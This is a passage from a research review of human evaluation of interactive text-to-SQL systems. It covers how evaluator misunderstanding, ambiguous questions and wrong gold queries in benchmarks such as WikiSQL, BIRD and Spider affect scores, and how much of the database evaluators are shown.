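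The errors in the SQLova test came from few replies. MISP-SQL showed people about half a prompt per question, or some 160 prompts over the 300 sessions. Real users ended with 25 fewer matching queries than the simulated user would have produced over the same number of sessions, a net loss of roughly one query for every six prompts. That loss cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking users, even though an evaluator who got five replies out of six right would seem competent to most observers.

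Yao and colleagues interviewed the students and learned that their main difficulty was working out what some of the questions meant. People aren't always good at explaining their own mistakes, but an inspection of the students' replies supported their account. Of the choices that differed from the simulated user's, 80% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong gold query.

### Evaluators who could see the gold query

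To test this explanation, Yao and colleagues ran the SQLova experiment again with one change. Before the interaction began, evaluators could look at the table's contents and at the gold query. Query match rose from 0.837 to 0.907 and execution accuracy from 0.880 to 0.937. The simulated user had scored 0.920 and 0.950, so the extra information closed about 84% of the gap in query match,

(0.907 − 0.837) / (0.920 − 0.837) ≈ 0.84,

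and about 81% of the gap in execution accuracy.

Yao and colleagues concluded that a "non-negligible part" of the gap came from evaluators who gave false feedback because they didn't fully understand the intent. The experiment supports this modest claim. It doesn't show that misunderstood intent caused 84% of the gap, because an evaluator can learn much more from the gold query than what the question meant.

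Evaluators who have the gold query can use it to answer the system's questions without understanding the test question, or even reading it. When MISP-SQL asks whether to consider any conditions about a column, for example, they can check whether the column appears in the query's conditions. Evaluators who work this way are doing by hand what the simulated user does automatically, so their score would be close to the simulated user's whatever had caused their earlier mistakes.

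Some of those mistakes probably had little to do with intent. A student puzzled by the prompt about "a value after any mathematical calculations" could see that the gold query contained no calculation and reply accordingly. If the gold query was wrong, seeing it would also change the replies of a student who had read the English correctly. In the ordinary test, that student would reply sensibly and the system would lose a mark. After seeing the gold query, the student would probably go along with its error, and the score would rise even though nobody had understood anything better.

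The 84% is therefore an upper limit, apart from sampling error, on the share of the gap that came from misunderstood intent, and the true share could be much lower. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the gold query from that of the table contents, since evaluators could see both. The contents alone might have been enough for the question about Kanjiža, but they would have helped much less with a question that was vague about what to count.

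Students who were shown the gold query came within about 1.3 points of the simulated user on both measures. If they had been inattentive or unable to handle yes/no prompts, they should have done badly in this condition too. The gold query may have kept them more attentive by making the task less tiring, but inattention still looks like a minor cause of the original gap.

Yao and colleagues give no significance test, and readers can't compute one from the published averages, which don't show how many questions improved and how many got worse. A two-sided sign test that counts each question once and ignores differences between students gives p = 0.016 if seven questions improved and none got worse. If nine improved and two got worse, the average rises by the same seven points but p = 0.065. The result is suggestive in either case but depends on very few questions. Yao and colleagues also don't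 report whether the same students took part in both versions. If they did, some of the improvement could come from having seen the questions before.

### How high is the simulated ceiling?

The simulated user is a high standard for people to meet because it has the gold query and is not affected by fatigue or badly worded prompts. Someone with a real need for an answer knows what they want to find out, but they may still misunderstand the system's prompts or want something different from the gold query.

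It isn't an absolute ceiling, though. Yao and colleagues programmed their simulated user to give up after three failed corrections in a row, and MISP-SQL asked it only about parts of the query where the parser's confidence fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, query match with SQLova was 0.912 on the full WikiSQL test set. It rose to 0.985 when they removed the threshold and had the system ask about every part, offering up to ten alternatives. That took 6.6 prompts per question instead of 0.8, which few people would put up with.

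We would like to know how MISP-SQL would have performed with people who had thought of the questions themselves, and so knew the intent but not the gold query. Their query match score would most likely have fallen between the 0.837 of the ordinary evaluators and the 0.907 of those who saw everything. SQLova scored 0.830 without help, so interaction could have added anywhere from 0.7 to 7.7 points, and a developer deciding whether to build the feature would want a narrower range.

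A researcher could narrow it by telling evaluators the intent in ordinary words without the SQL, or by showing them the table without the gold query. Yao and colleagues did neither. Later user studies of database assistants mostly had other aims, but they differ in how they told participants what to look for.

### Repairing queries that are already wrong

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues asked 26 people to repair queries that parsers had got wrong on Spider. For each task, participants saw a written description, the database and one of four ways of fixing the query: editing the SQL directly, using step-by-step explanations with drop-down menus, looking at a diagram of the query, or answering questions in a dialogue modelled on MISP. The order of the tasks and tools was random.

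Participants repaired 55% of the queries by direct editing, 56% with the explanations, 60% with the diagram and 53% with the dialogue. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). Sixteen of the 26 participants ranked the dialogue least useful.

Every query started out wrong, so a misreading could prevent a repair but couldn't spoil a good query. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the MISP-SQL scores, because most of the WikiSQL drafts in that evaluation were right to begin with. Ning and colleagues don't describe checking whether participants understood the task description. Nearly half of the attempted repairs failed, and we can't tell how many of those failures began with a misreading.

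Participants could also have failed for many other reasons. Success fell from 73% on easy queries to 30% on hard ones, which could equally be due to difficult SQL or difficult English. One participant asked the dialogue system to change a column in one part of the query and found that it had changed another part too. Ning and colleagues think the tools showed no benefit mainly because the errors were harder than those in earlier evaluations. They also acknowledge that the setting was artificial and lacked the context of a real task.

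Two decisions about the data make the lack of a difference harder to interpret. Ning and colleagues discarded tasks that participants skipped without making a change, just under 10% of the total, and these may have included some of the tasks people understood least. They also counted a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the tool on offer. Experts used the step-by-step explanations only 53% of the time, compared with 86% for novices, so the direct editing results included extra tasks done by experts, which could have hidden a real benefit of the other tools.

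### Same tasks, different interfaces

SQLucid is a later system that explains a query in numbered steps, highlights the matching data and lets the user rewrite any step in English. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes a study in which 30 participants reached 85% accuracy with SQLucid, 67% with the menu-based tool that Ning and colleagues had also tested, and 56% with MISP. The participants read task descriptions from Spider and then asked each system the question themselves. The percentages exclude tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach.

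Everyone used all three systems on tasks from the same pool, so they should have misread the descriptions about equally often with each at the start. Most of the 29-point difference between SQLucid and MISP must therefore come from the interfaces. The 85% also suggests that misreading was not very common on the tasks people finished, since someone who has misread a task will seldom get the right query. SQLucid may have corrected some misreadings by showing people the data. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that the assigned questions are to blame whenever people do badly with a dialogue system.

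Ipeirotis and Zheng's own experiment spelled out what each task required more fully than most experiments do. They gave 12 questions from BIRD, a benchmark of realistic database questions, to 20 people who already knew SQL. Ten used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o and ten wrote their queries by hand. Every task came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, sometimes in near-SQL. One hint explained "most orders" as `MAX(COUNT(order_id))`.

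These hints are a milder version of the full information in the MISP-SQL experiment. They resolve much of the ambiguity in the wording, but they also reveal part of the answer. Participants still got only 46% of the tasks right with the assistant and 64% by hand, measured against BIRD's gold answers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 points to 14 if one session in which the assistant kept timing out is excluded. Participants with the assistant took 31% less time per query.

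The low scores in both groups show that people can still get many answers wrong after being told what a question means. The MISP-SQL evaluators only had to reply yes or no, with the answer beside them, while Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants had to produce or approve an entire query. Most of the wrong queries ran without an error message and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks while they worked didn't reliably predict whether their final answer was right, which fits the confident ratings in the DialSQL study.

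Ipeirotis and Zheng also asked participants to think aloud and could analyse 11 of the recordings. They looked for behaviour such as confusion, hesitation and checking the schema. These can suggest that someone is struggling, but a person who confidently misreads the task may show none of them.

### Participants who choose their own reading

Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PLEASQLARIFY*, let participants decide what each test question meant, so there was no intended meaning to convey. Their system generates many possible queries for an ambiguous question, groups them by their results and helps the user narrow them down. Twelve participants received five deliberately ambiguous questions about a film database. For each question, they first said aloud what they took it to mean, then explored the possible queries and tried to find the one that best fitted their reading.

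No reply in this study can be false feedback in the usual sense, because the participant decides what the right answer is. The researchers also recorded that decision before the system could influence it. None of the other studies described here collected such a record, though asking for it takes only about a minute per question.

Participants completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Unlike the other figures, this one doesn't measure accuracy, because two of the three subtasks for each question involved describing groups of queries or explaining how they differed. On the remaining subtask, seven of the 12 participants failed at least once to find their original reading. These failures don't necessarily mean they were confused, because the system could only offer queries that a language model had already generated, and several participants complained that the selection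 was too narrow.

Four participants said they hadn't noticed a question was ambiguous until the system showed them the alternatives. One realised only while exploring that films "lasting two hours" might mean exactly two hours or at least two hours. If Chan and colleagues had asked beforehand whether the questions were clear, these participants would presumably have said yes. Researchers who want to check understanding should therefore ask evaluators how they interpret each question, because asking whether they understand it will miss the cases that matter most.

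Five participants also came across a query they preferred to the one they had set out to find. This is a good outcome in real use, but in a test with a gold answer, the switch could count as an error, or could lead an evaluator who had misread the question to the correct answer.

### Ratings from people, accuracy from a program

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, studied whether it is better to clarify ambiguous questions in conversation or with a panel of multiple-choice options. Their benchmark consists of questions with several reasonable readings, such as "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue can be before or after discounts and can include or exclude returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year can apply to the date of the order, of receipt or of something in between.

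Eight people who regularly analyse data tried both versions, working with each on two benchmark questions and one of their own. They found the panel less demanding and less frustrating than the conversation, and rated their confidence in the results at 5.38 out of 7 with the panel and 5.25 with the conversation. Hu and colleagues don't describe telling participants which reading of the benchmark questions to aim for, and they didn't score the answers. An analyst at the company would know which revenue figure she needed, but a participant can choose any of them and feel confident in the result. The published ratings combine assigned and self-composed questions, so we can't see whether people felt differently about their own.

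The accuracy figures come entirely from a simulated user. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, accuracy was 43.7% with conversation and 42.4% with the panel. The simulated user is a language model given the intended reading of each ambiguous phrase. An early version tended to reveal readings that the system hadn't asked about, which would have made the systems look better than they were. Hu and colleagues fixed this by having it first identify the phrase a question was about and then answer only about that phrase.

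Even a user who always knows the intent can't help a system that doesn't ask about it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol produced the right result 74.6% of the time when it received all the intended readings in advance, but only 51.8% when it had to find the ambiguities and ask about them. If the same test used people who didn't know the intended readings, their mistakes would add to this loss, and the final score wouldn't show how much of the total came from the people and how much from the system.

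With the notes behind the ARCS benchmark, a researcher could run the condition missing from the MISP-SQL experiment. For the revenue question, one version of the intended reading is revenue before discounts, including returned items, by the supplier's nation and the date of receipt. The researcher could give some evaluators that description without the SQL, give others only the question, and compare their replies. Evaluators with the description would know what the asker wanted but, much like a real user, would still have to work out what each prompt meant and whether the system's query was right.

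## Item-by-item analysis: evaluator error, unclear question or wrong gold answer

Average scores, such as those from the MISP-SQL experiments, can't show why a particular reply went wrong. Researchers can learn more by examining the question, the reply and the gold answer together for each disagreement. Several teams have done this, some with people's replies and some with system output, and have repeatedly found that the gold answer itself was wrong. A reply that disagrees with the gold answer is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that an evaluator misunderstood anything.

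### Four causes of disagreement

The evaluator may have misread a clear question. In *IQA*, Zafar, Dubey and colleagues (2020) describe a user who was given the question "In which state is Red Willow Creek?" and confirmed a query about Willow Creek mine. The wording is clear, so the user probably didn't look closely enough at the name.

A question may also have several fair readings. One question in the BIRD benchmark is "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, point out that this could mean the district with the best single school or the district whose schools do best on average. The gold query uses the first reading. An evaluator who uses the second will disagree with it even if they understand the English.

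Sometimes a question names something the evaluator doesn't know, as with Kanjiža. An unfamiliar name does less harm if the rest of the question explains it. Another WikiSQL question asks what heavy vehicles pay at the Verkeerdevlei toll plaza. SQLova searched for that name in a column of toll charges, but a person who has never heard of Verkeerdevlei can tell from the question that it is a place.

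The remaining possibility is that the gold answer is wrong. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found a BIRD question about people who had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. Its gold query used a threshold of 10 instead. If an evaluator correctly tells the system to use 1,000, the system loses a mark for following that instruction.

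Evaluator errors, unclear questions and wrong gold answers need different remedies. Clearer instructions or a second look may correct a misreading, and background information can explain an unfamiliar name. If a question has several fair readings, researchers can tell evaluators which one to use or accept all of them. These remedies don't help when the gold answer is wrong, because a better-informed evaluator will disagree with it more consistently.

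### What the 80% figure combines

In the MISP-SQL test, 80% of the choices that differed from the simulated user's involved an ambiguous question or a wrong gold query. Yao and colleagues don't report how many involved each, although the two problems affect the results differently. Real users would have known what they meant by an ambiguous question, so ambiguity made the test understate the benefit of interaction. Where the gold query was wrong, real users would have given much the same replies as the evaluators, and the error was in the marking. The simulated user would have steered the system towards the wrong query, which would then have been marked correct.

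The figure also describes the questions on which people departed from the simulated user, but doesn't quite explain why they did. To interpret it, we need to know how common such questions were among all those the system asked about. An earlier analysis by Hwang and colleagues gives a rough idea. SQLova's query differed from the gold query on 1,533 of the 8,421 questions in WikiSQL's development set, and they inspected a random sample of 100 of these.

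| Finding | Questions, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Column names don't give enough information | 21 |
| Several queries are valid | 3 |
| Question needs a query within a query | 1 |
| Question is ambiguous | 1 |
| Gold query wrong, SQLova right | 41 |
| Gold query and SQLova both wrong | 8 |
| Gold query right, SQLova wrong | 25 |

Hwang and colleagues classed the 26 questions in the top four rows as unanswerable from the information given. Of the other 74, 49 had a wrong gold query, so 75 of the 100 questions had one problem or the other. MISP-SQL mostly prompts the user where SQLova's predictions are uncertain, so its prompts probably clustered on similar questions. If so, even evaluators who replied at random would have disagreed with the simulated user mainly on questions with these problems.

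The 75% makes the 80% much weaker evidence of what caused the replies. It isn't an exact baseline, because more than a quarter of MISP-SQL's prompts concerned parts of a query that were already right, and not all of the "unanswerable" questions are ambiguous. Yao and colleagues could have strengthened their evidence by also inspecting a sample of the choices that agreed with the simulated user. If ambiguous questions were much rarer among those, ambiguity would be a more convincing explanation.

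### Clear questions that the column names can't answer

Most of the 26 unanswerable questions are clear to a person. One asks for the score between Marseille and Manchester United in the second leg of a Champions League tie. The table has a "Team" column and an "Opponent" column, and neither the question nor the column names show which club is in which. If the system asked about the "Team" column, even a football fan who had thought of the question herself would not know the answer. A wrong reply here comes from not seeing the table's contents rather than from using assigned questions, so explaining the question's intent would not prevent it, but showing the evaluator a few rows of the table would.

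Another question is how many capital cities Australia has. The table has one column for the name foreigners use for each capital and another for the name locals use. SQLova counted one column, the gold query counted the other, and both returned 1. The queries don't match, even though nobody misunderstood anything.

The errors in the gold queries also follow a pattern, with 45 of the 49 involving a wrong choice about whether to count, add up or otherwise summarise the results. For example, the gold query for "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?" counts the entries for that episode and returns 1. SQLova returned 13.13, which is plainly what the asker would want.

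WikiSQL's queries came before its questions, so when the two disagree, one could equally say that the paraphrase is wrong. Hwang and colleagues treat the English wording as correct, which seems sensible because it is all that an evaluator or a system sees. A "wrong gold answer" in WikiSQL is therefore one that doesn't fit the wording, whatever the program originally produced.

If the sample is representative, SQLova was right in 41% of the cases marked wrong. Counting those cases, about 630 questions, as correct would raise its query-match score on the development set from roughly 82% to 89%. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because Hwang and colleagues inspected only mismatches and so would have missed cases where SQLova was marked correct for making the same mistake as the gold query.

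Their test of crowd workers comes closer to isolating human error, because the workers saw the full tables and the marking used corrected gold answers. The workers got 88.3% of the questions right. The other 11.7% were mostly due to misreading (including confusing "and" with "or"), carelessness and real ambiguity. On the same questions, SQLova scored 86.8%, or 91.0% with an addition that discards queries that fail to run or return nothing. People who make about as many mistakes as the system can still correct it, but only if they tend to fail on different questions.

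### People who confirm a different query

Zafar and colleagues looked at whole queries that people had accepted. Their system, IQA, answers questions from DBpedia, a large collection of facts taken from Wikipedia. It asks the user to accept or reject interpretations of parts of the question, then to confirm a complete query. Fifteen postgraduate computer science students each worked through about 12 questions. One version chose the prompts that would narrow the possibilities fastest, and another also favoured prompts that were easy to understand. The students arrived at the gold query 62.0% of the time with the first version and 72.2% with the second.

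These scores are for a favourable set of questions. Zafar and colleagues chose only questions for which IQA could produce the gold query, so a simulated user who always picked the right option could have scored 100%. They also report removing any question that a student marked as incomprehensible, which cut the set from 90 to 80, but elsewhere they write that they counted skipped questions as failures. If they did remove these questions, they took out some of those on which people were most likely to lose the intent, and this raised the scores.

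Both groups of students worked on the same questions, so misread questions are unlikely to explain the ten-point difference between the two versions. Clearer prompts are a better explanation. However, each student used only one version, and with seven or eight people in each group, some of the gap could reflect differences between the students.

Students rejected 11% of the failures because they couldn't understand the question or the options, and declined to confirm the final query in another 15%. In the rest, they confirmed a query that differed from the gold one. Zafar and colleagues inspected all of these.

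| Difference from the gold query | Share | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Relation with the same meaning | 43.4% | Gold query too narrow |
| Condition on the type of thing included or left out | 8.6% | Gold query too narrow |
| Wrong relation | 19.5% | User's mistake |
| Similar name confused | 4.5% | User's mistake |
| Query structured differently | 4.5% | User's mistake |
| Different type of answer | 19.5% | User chose another type |

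A relation links two things, such as a football club and its ground. DBpedia has both a "stadium" and a "homeStadium" relation, and a student who picked the wrong one for Spartak Moscow had still understood the question. Just over half of the deviations were harmless in this way. Where the type of answer differed, a student might accept a list when the gold query returned yes or no. The student may have misread the question or simply not noticed the difference.

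It is not always easy to tell a harmless difference from a mistake. One question reads "List the producer of the TV shows whose company is HBO." Zafar and colleagues treat "distributor" as a wrong reading of "company", but HBO does distribute shows, and the question is odd enough that a careful person might choose that reading.

Zafar and colleagues illustrate a structural mistake with the question "Who are the predecessors of John Randolph of Roanoke?" The first query retrieves Randolph's predecessors, and the second retrieves people who had Randolph as their predecessor, meaning his successors. The two queries aren't labelled, but in the other examples the user's choice seems to come first. If it does here too, the user was right and the gold query was backwards.

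### Audits of newer benchmarks

One would expect fewer errors in BIRD than in WikiSQL, whose construction was unusual. People wrote both BIRD's questions and its queries, with two annotators working independently and an expert reviewing the result. Several teams have since checked BIRD and Spider or their successors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts review problems flagged by an AI agent and then search for similar ones. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day manual check of BIRD's whole development set. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, two SQL experts judged questions from Spider-Realistic, a variant of Spider, without knowing which ones an AI had flagged.

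| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD's development set | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |
| Zhu and Choi | About 2,500 from BIRD's training set | 61.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 at random from BIRD's development set | 34.0% |
| *MCI-SQL* | All 1,534 in BIRD's development set | 27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Spider-Realistic (estimate for all 508) | 17.5% (gold query only) |

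BIRD's maintainers published a revised development set in November 2025. It still contains 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found in their random sample.

The rates differ so much partly because the auditors don't agree on what an error is. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses a BIRD question that asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease were tested in certain years without staying in hospital. The gold query counts a patient once for every examination, while a system's query counted each patient only once. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous, since someone interested in the hospital's workload might want the larger number. Jin and Zhu usually treat a failure to remove duplicates as an error in the gold query, which seems the more natural view here because the question asks for the number of patients.

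Auditors also find more errors when they search more thoroughly. Zhu and Choi's experts examined each question on their own before reading the report of the AI reviewer that Jin and Zhu had also used. The reviewer had found only 24.5% of the errors. Jin and Zhu's experts concentrated on what it flagged and on similar cases, so even 52.8% may be an undercount by their own definition.

Most of these errors are in the SQL rather than the question. Zhu and Choi corrected the gold query in 52.1% of their items and the question in 26.2%. Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of their 498 BIRD questions, or about 16%. Zhou and colleagues attributed 14 errors to ambiguity in a larger sample that included their 200 random questions, so ambiguity affected at most 7% of the 200. Estimates of ambiguity therefore vary at least as much as estimates of error overall, which makes it hard to estimate how often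 evaluators are likely to misunderstand a question's intent.

Annotators can lack background knowledge just as evaluators can. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader. Jin and Zhu found gold queries that didn't count these drivers as finishers, apparently because the annotator didn't know the notation. An evaluator who follows motor racing would reply correctly but appear to have misunderstood the question.

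Klopfenstein and colleagues studied disagreements that the usual marking misses. They took queries that had returned the same result as the gold query on BIRD's own database and searched for small databases on which the results would differ. In a random sample of 50 such cases from one system, the system's query was wrong in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%. The gold query was wrong in most of the others. For 36 questions, all ten systems they tested produced a query that differed from the gold one. The gold query was wrong for 31 of these questions, three were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only two.

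Unless researchers correct faulty gold queries first, part of any gap between people and a simulated user may come from people being right.

### Errors large enough to change rankings

Jin and Zhu checked 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and re-ran 16 systems on all 100. Twelve systems scored higher afterwards and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

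A ranking based on 100 questions is bound to be unsteady, because each question is worth a percentage point. But before the corrections, the ranking on these questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample is unlikely to explain most of the reshuffling. Zhou and colleagues also simulated the effect of errors on the full set. They estimate that differences of up to about five points between systems are unreliable, so the leading system can't be told apart from the next 20.

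When only the gold SQL queries were corrected and the questions were left as they were, the ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected ranking. Unclear questions seem to affect some systems more than others, even with no user involved.

Unclear questions and faulty hints may matter less for strong systems. Zhu and Choi's best model scored 93.8% on a version of BIRD's questions with everything corrected and 91.4% on a version with only the SQL corrected. The 2.4-point gap is a rough indication of how much those flaws lowered its score, though the gold queries also differ between the two versions.

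### What an inspector can learn about intent

An inspector can establish that a question allows more than one reading or that the gold query contradicts it. It is harder to tell which reading the question's author intended, because the inspector is usually an outsider too. One BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. There have been many French Grands Prix, and the question doesn't specify a year or whether to give the driver's name or ID number. Jin and Zhu rewrote it to cover every year and ask for the ID. The new version is clear enough to mark systems fairly, but it doesn't establish whether someone who read the original question differently misunderstood its author.

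Even experts with plenty of time don't always agree. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, two doctoral students independently judged whether each gold query answered its question, and they agreed on 86% of 298 items. The students could look at the query and the database, so an evaluator who sees only the question and some column names will probably find the intent harder to judge.

An evaluator's thinking is also hard to infer from a reply. A "no" to the question about Kanjiža could come from a misreading, a confusing prompt or a slip of the mouse. An inspector who knows that the reply disagreed with the gold answer may find an ambiguity that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by mixing flagged questions with others and hiding which were which. Their experts judged the gold query defective in 54.8% of the flagged questions and 20.0% of the comparison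 group. Without that group, readers might have attributed every defect found to the AI's skill at spotting them. The same precaution would suit a study of evaluators' replies.

Recordings can supply some of the missing evidence. Ipeirotis and Zheng checked the gold answers to their 12 questions against the prompts that participants had seen and the recordings of participants thinking aloud. They found one outright mismatch. They also found a discrepancy in a question about how many authors are named Adam. The hint gave a condition that matches only the exact name "Adam", while the gold query also counted "Adam-Troy Castro". A participant who used the exact match may have wanted to exclude him, copied the hint without thinking, or believed that the condition would include him. The query would be the same in each case, but the participant might well say different things while writing it.

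## Comparing study protocols: how much of the data evaluators see

Before a test, researchers have to decide how much of the database evaluators may see. If they see only the column names, most evaluators can't tell where Kanjiža belongs. If they can see the records, they can find it, but they may also find the answer or pick up details a real user wouldn't know. Yao and colleagues call this second problem overexposure.

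In a test with gold answers, misreading the questions lowers the score, and showing evaluators too much of the data raises it. A researcher who reveals more of the data may therefore replace one error with the other, without knowing which is larger.

### One question under five protocols

Suppose that a company keeps this table, called "deliveries". The table and the question about it are invented.

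| Customer | Depot | Driver | Month | Crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Street School | Perth | Morag Bain | 03 | 12 |
| Rosa's Café | Leith | Tom Reid | 03 | 8 |
| Station Hotel | Alloa | Morag Bain | 03 | 20 |
| Rosa's Café | Alloa | Tom Reid | 03 | 5 |
| Hill Street School | Alloa | Tom Reid | 04 | 15 |

A manager asks, "What was the March total for Alloa?" She wants the number of crates that left the Alloa depot in March. An evaluator who receives her question has to work out what Alloa is and what "total" counts, both of which the manager knows. The query also has to use "03" rather than "March", and the manager may not know that months are stored that way in the database.

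In the DialSQL study, evaluators saw only column names. In our example, such evaluators could match March to the Month column, but they might take Alloa for a customer or a driver unless they knew it is a Scottish town. They would probably guess that "total" means crates, because no other column holds amounts. If the system proposed the condition that Month equals "March", both they and the manager would accept it, and the query would find nothing.

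Evaluators who tested MISP-SQL on Spider also saw table names. A table name like "deliveries" shows what each row is, but it also raises the possibility that "total" means the number of deliveries. Extra information can therefore make an evaluator justifiably less sure of the intent.

*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) showed evaluators the table and column names plus the first two rows of each table. The evaluators were crowd workers who knew no SQL, and their work produced SPLASH, a collection of corrections to faulty queries. They read a Spider question and a step-by-step English explanation of a query, then decided whether the query answered the question. If it didn't, they wrote a correction of at most 15 words. In the example, Perth and Leith appear under Depot, so a worker who recognised them as places could guess that Alloa is a depot too.

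Those two rows also show how the database writes months. The SPLASH instructions forbade workers to use the example values in their corrections, which would rule out "use 03 instead of March". This is a sensible precaution, but workers could still learn something from the values and phrase it another way.

*CoSQL* (Yu and colleagues, 2019) let people see much more of the data. In its conversations, a crowd worker played the user and a student who knew SQL played the system. The worker had to read through several tables from the database before seeing a goal question taken from Spider. Workers had to ask at least three questions, using the goal as a guide, but they could also ask about other things. They saw the result of every query. A worker with the deliveries table could find Alloa, add 20 and 5, and know the answer before asking anything.

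Misreading the goal does little harm in CoSQL. If the worker thinks "total" means the number of deliveries, they will ask for that, and the student will write a query for it. The student can also ask the worker to clarify a request. But the student also sees the goal question, and might use it to guess what the worker means. A real system wouldn't see that question, so the recorded queries may fit the workers' intentions better than the wording alone would allow.

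Finally, evaluators in the extra MISP-SQL condition could see the table and the gold query, which would give them everything, including the "03".

| Protocol | Evaluators see | What Alloa is | What "total" counts | Month format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialSQL | Column names | Unclear | Probably crates | Hidden |
| MISP-SQL on Spider | Column and table names | Unclear | Crates or deliveries | Hidden |
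| SPLASH | Names and two rows per table | Probably a depot | Crates or deliveries | Visible |
| CoSQL | Table contents | A depot | Crates or deliveries | Visible |
| MISP-SQL, extra condition | Contents and gold query | A depot | Crates | Visible |

Seeing records helps evaluators with unfamiliar names, but they cannot learn from any number of rows what the manager meant by "total". Two rows are enough to show them the month format. A protocol can therefore give evaluators an unfair advantage without showing them enough to understand the question.

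### Do users already know the database?

Elgohary and colleagues justify the two rows by pointing to the system's likely users. They cite Hendrix and colleagues, who observed in 1978 that many executives and officials have a good idea of what kind of information their databases hold but need someone else to retrieve it. An evaluator who has never seen the database needs some substitute for this familiarity.

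The assumption is reasonable for an analyst who works with the same database every week, or for the manager in the example. But these people know much more than they could learn from two rows. The manager can name every depot, so she would not mistake Alloa for a driver. For users like her, the SPLASH protocol shows evaluators too little of the data.

It poorly describes a journalist searching a government database for the first time, or an employee in their first week. They may know what they want to find out but not what the tables contain, and two rows could be more than they would see before asking a question. The same protocol can therefore show evaluators less data than some users would see and more than others would. Users who know what kind of information a database holds may also not know how it is stored, so even the manager could be surprised by "03".

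The SPLASH workers judged queries well. Elgohary and colleagues mixed 427 correct queries into a set of 5,409, and workers recognised 96.4% of them as correct. Workers also accepted 279 queries that didn't match the gold query, and a manual check found that 95.5% of these were equivalent to it.

These figures don't show that seeing the two rows improved accuracy, because every worker saw them. Elgohary and colleagues also removed workers who gave inaccurate corrections and had their work redone, so the accuracy is that of a selected group. Workers may not have needed any data for many of the questions. In the example Elgohary and colleagues publish, the question asks for instructors who advise students from the Math department, while the query finds instructors who belong to that department. A careful reader can spot the mistake from the wording, and Math doesn't appear in the two rows shown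 from each table.

### When extra knowledge is unfair

The argument against showing evaluators the records is that they can then correct mistakes that real users couldn't. Suppose one system searches for "March" and asks the user to confirm it, while another works out that the database uses "03". Evaluators who have seen the table will correct the first system, so the two may get the same score, although the second would do better with real users. Showing the records can therefore raise scores and hide differences between systems.

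The harm depends on what evaluators can tell the system. Evaluators who can type a correction can replace "March" with "03". Those who can only answer yes or no can reject "March", but the system still has to find the right value among its own guesses.

How much data evaluators should see also depends on what the finished product will show. Some database assistants display the matching records while the user works, and hiding them from evaluators would make the test less realistic. Showing CoSQL workers results during a conversation was fair because a real user would see them too. Making the workers read tables beforehand is harder to justify, unless real users would also start by reading them.

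Yao and colleagues argue that overexposure is likely but don't measure it. Their extra condition can't provide an estimate, because it also revealed the gold query.

Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, measured how much seeing a database's contents helps a program. They ran a parser called RAT-SQL with and without access to the contents, on Spider's development questions and on Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 of those questions from which they had removed or reworded most mentions of column names.

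| RAT-SQL with BERT | Spider | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| Schema and contents | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| Gain from contents | 2.5 points | 9.7 points |

The contents helped almost four times as much when the questions didn't name the columns. Some of this difference may arise because Deng and colleagues picked questions that involve conditions or sorting, where contents are more likely to matter. People also know things about the world that this parser didn't. Still, evaluators would very probably show a similar pattern, with the records making little difference to questions like the one about York College and a large difference to questions like the one about Kanjiža.

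### Writing questions with the source in view

What people see of the database also affects the questions they write. Having evaluators write their own questions is one way to guarantee that they understand them, but they can hardly do that without knowing something about the database.

Research on question answering from text gives an idea of what to expect. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph that answered them. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google because they wanted to know something. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) compares two ways of finding answers in Wikipedia on these and three other collections. BM25 is a standard keyword search, while ORQA is a learned search that can match a question to a passage with different wording. The paper reports the percentage of test questions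 that each answered exactly.

| Collection | What the question writer knew | Keyword search | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Neither the answer nor the source | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | Neither the answer nor the source | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Neither the answer nor the source | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | The answer | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | The answer and the source | 33.2 | 20.2 |

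The learned search did clearly better on all three collections whose question writers didn't know the answers, but lost by 13 points on SQuAD. A researcher who tested only on SQuAD would have chosen the worse system for people who ask questions because they don't know the answers.

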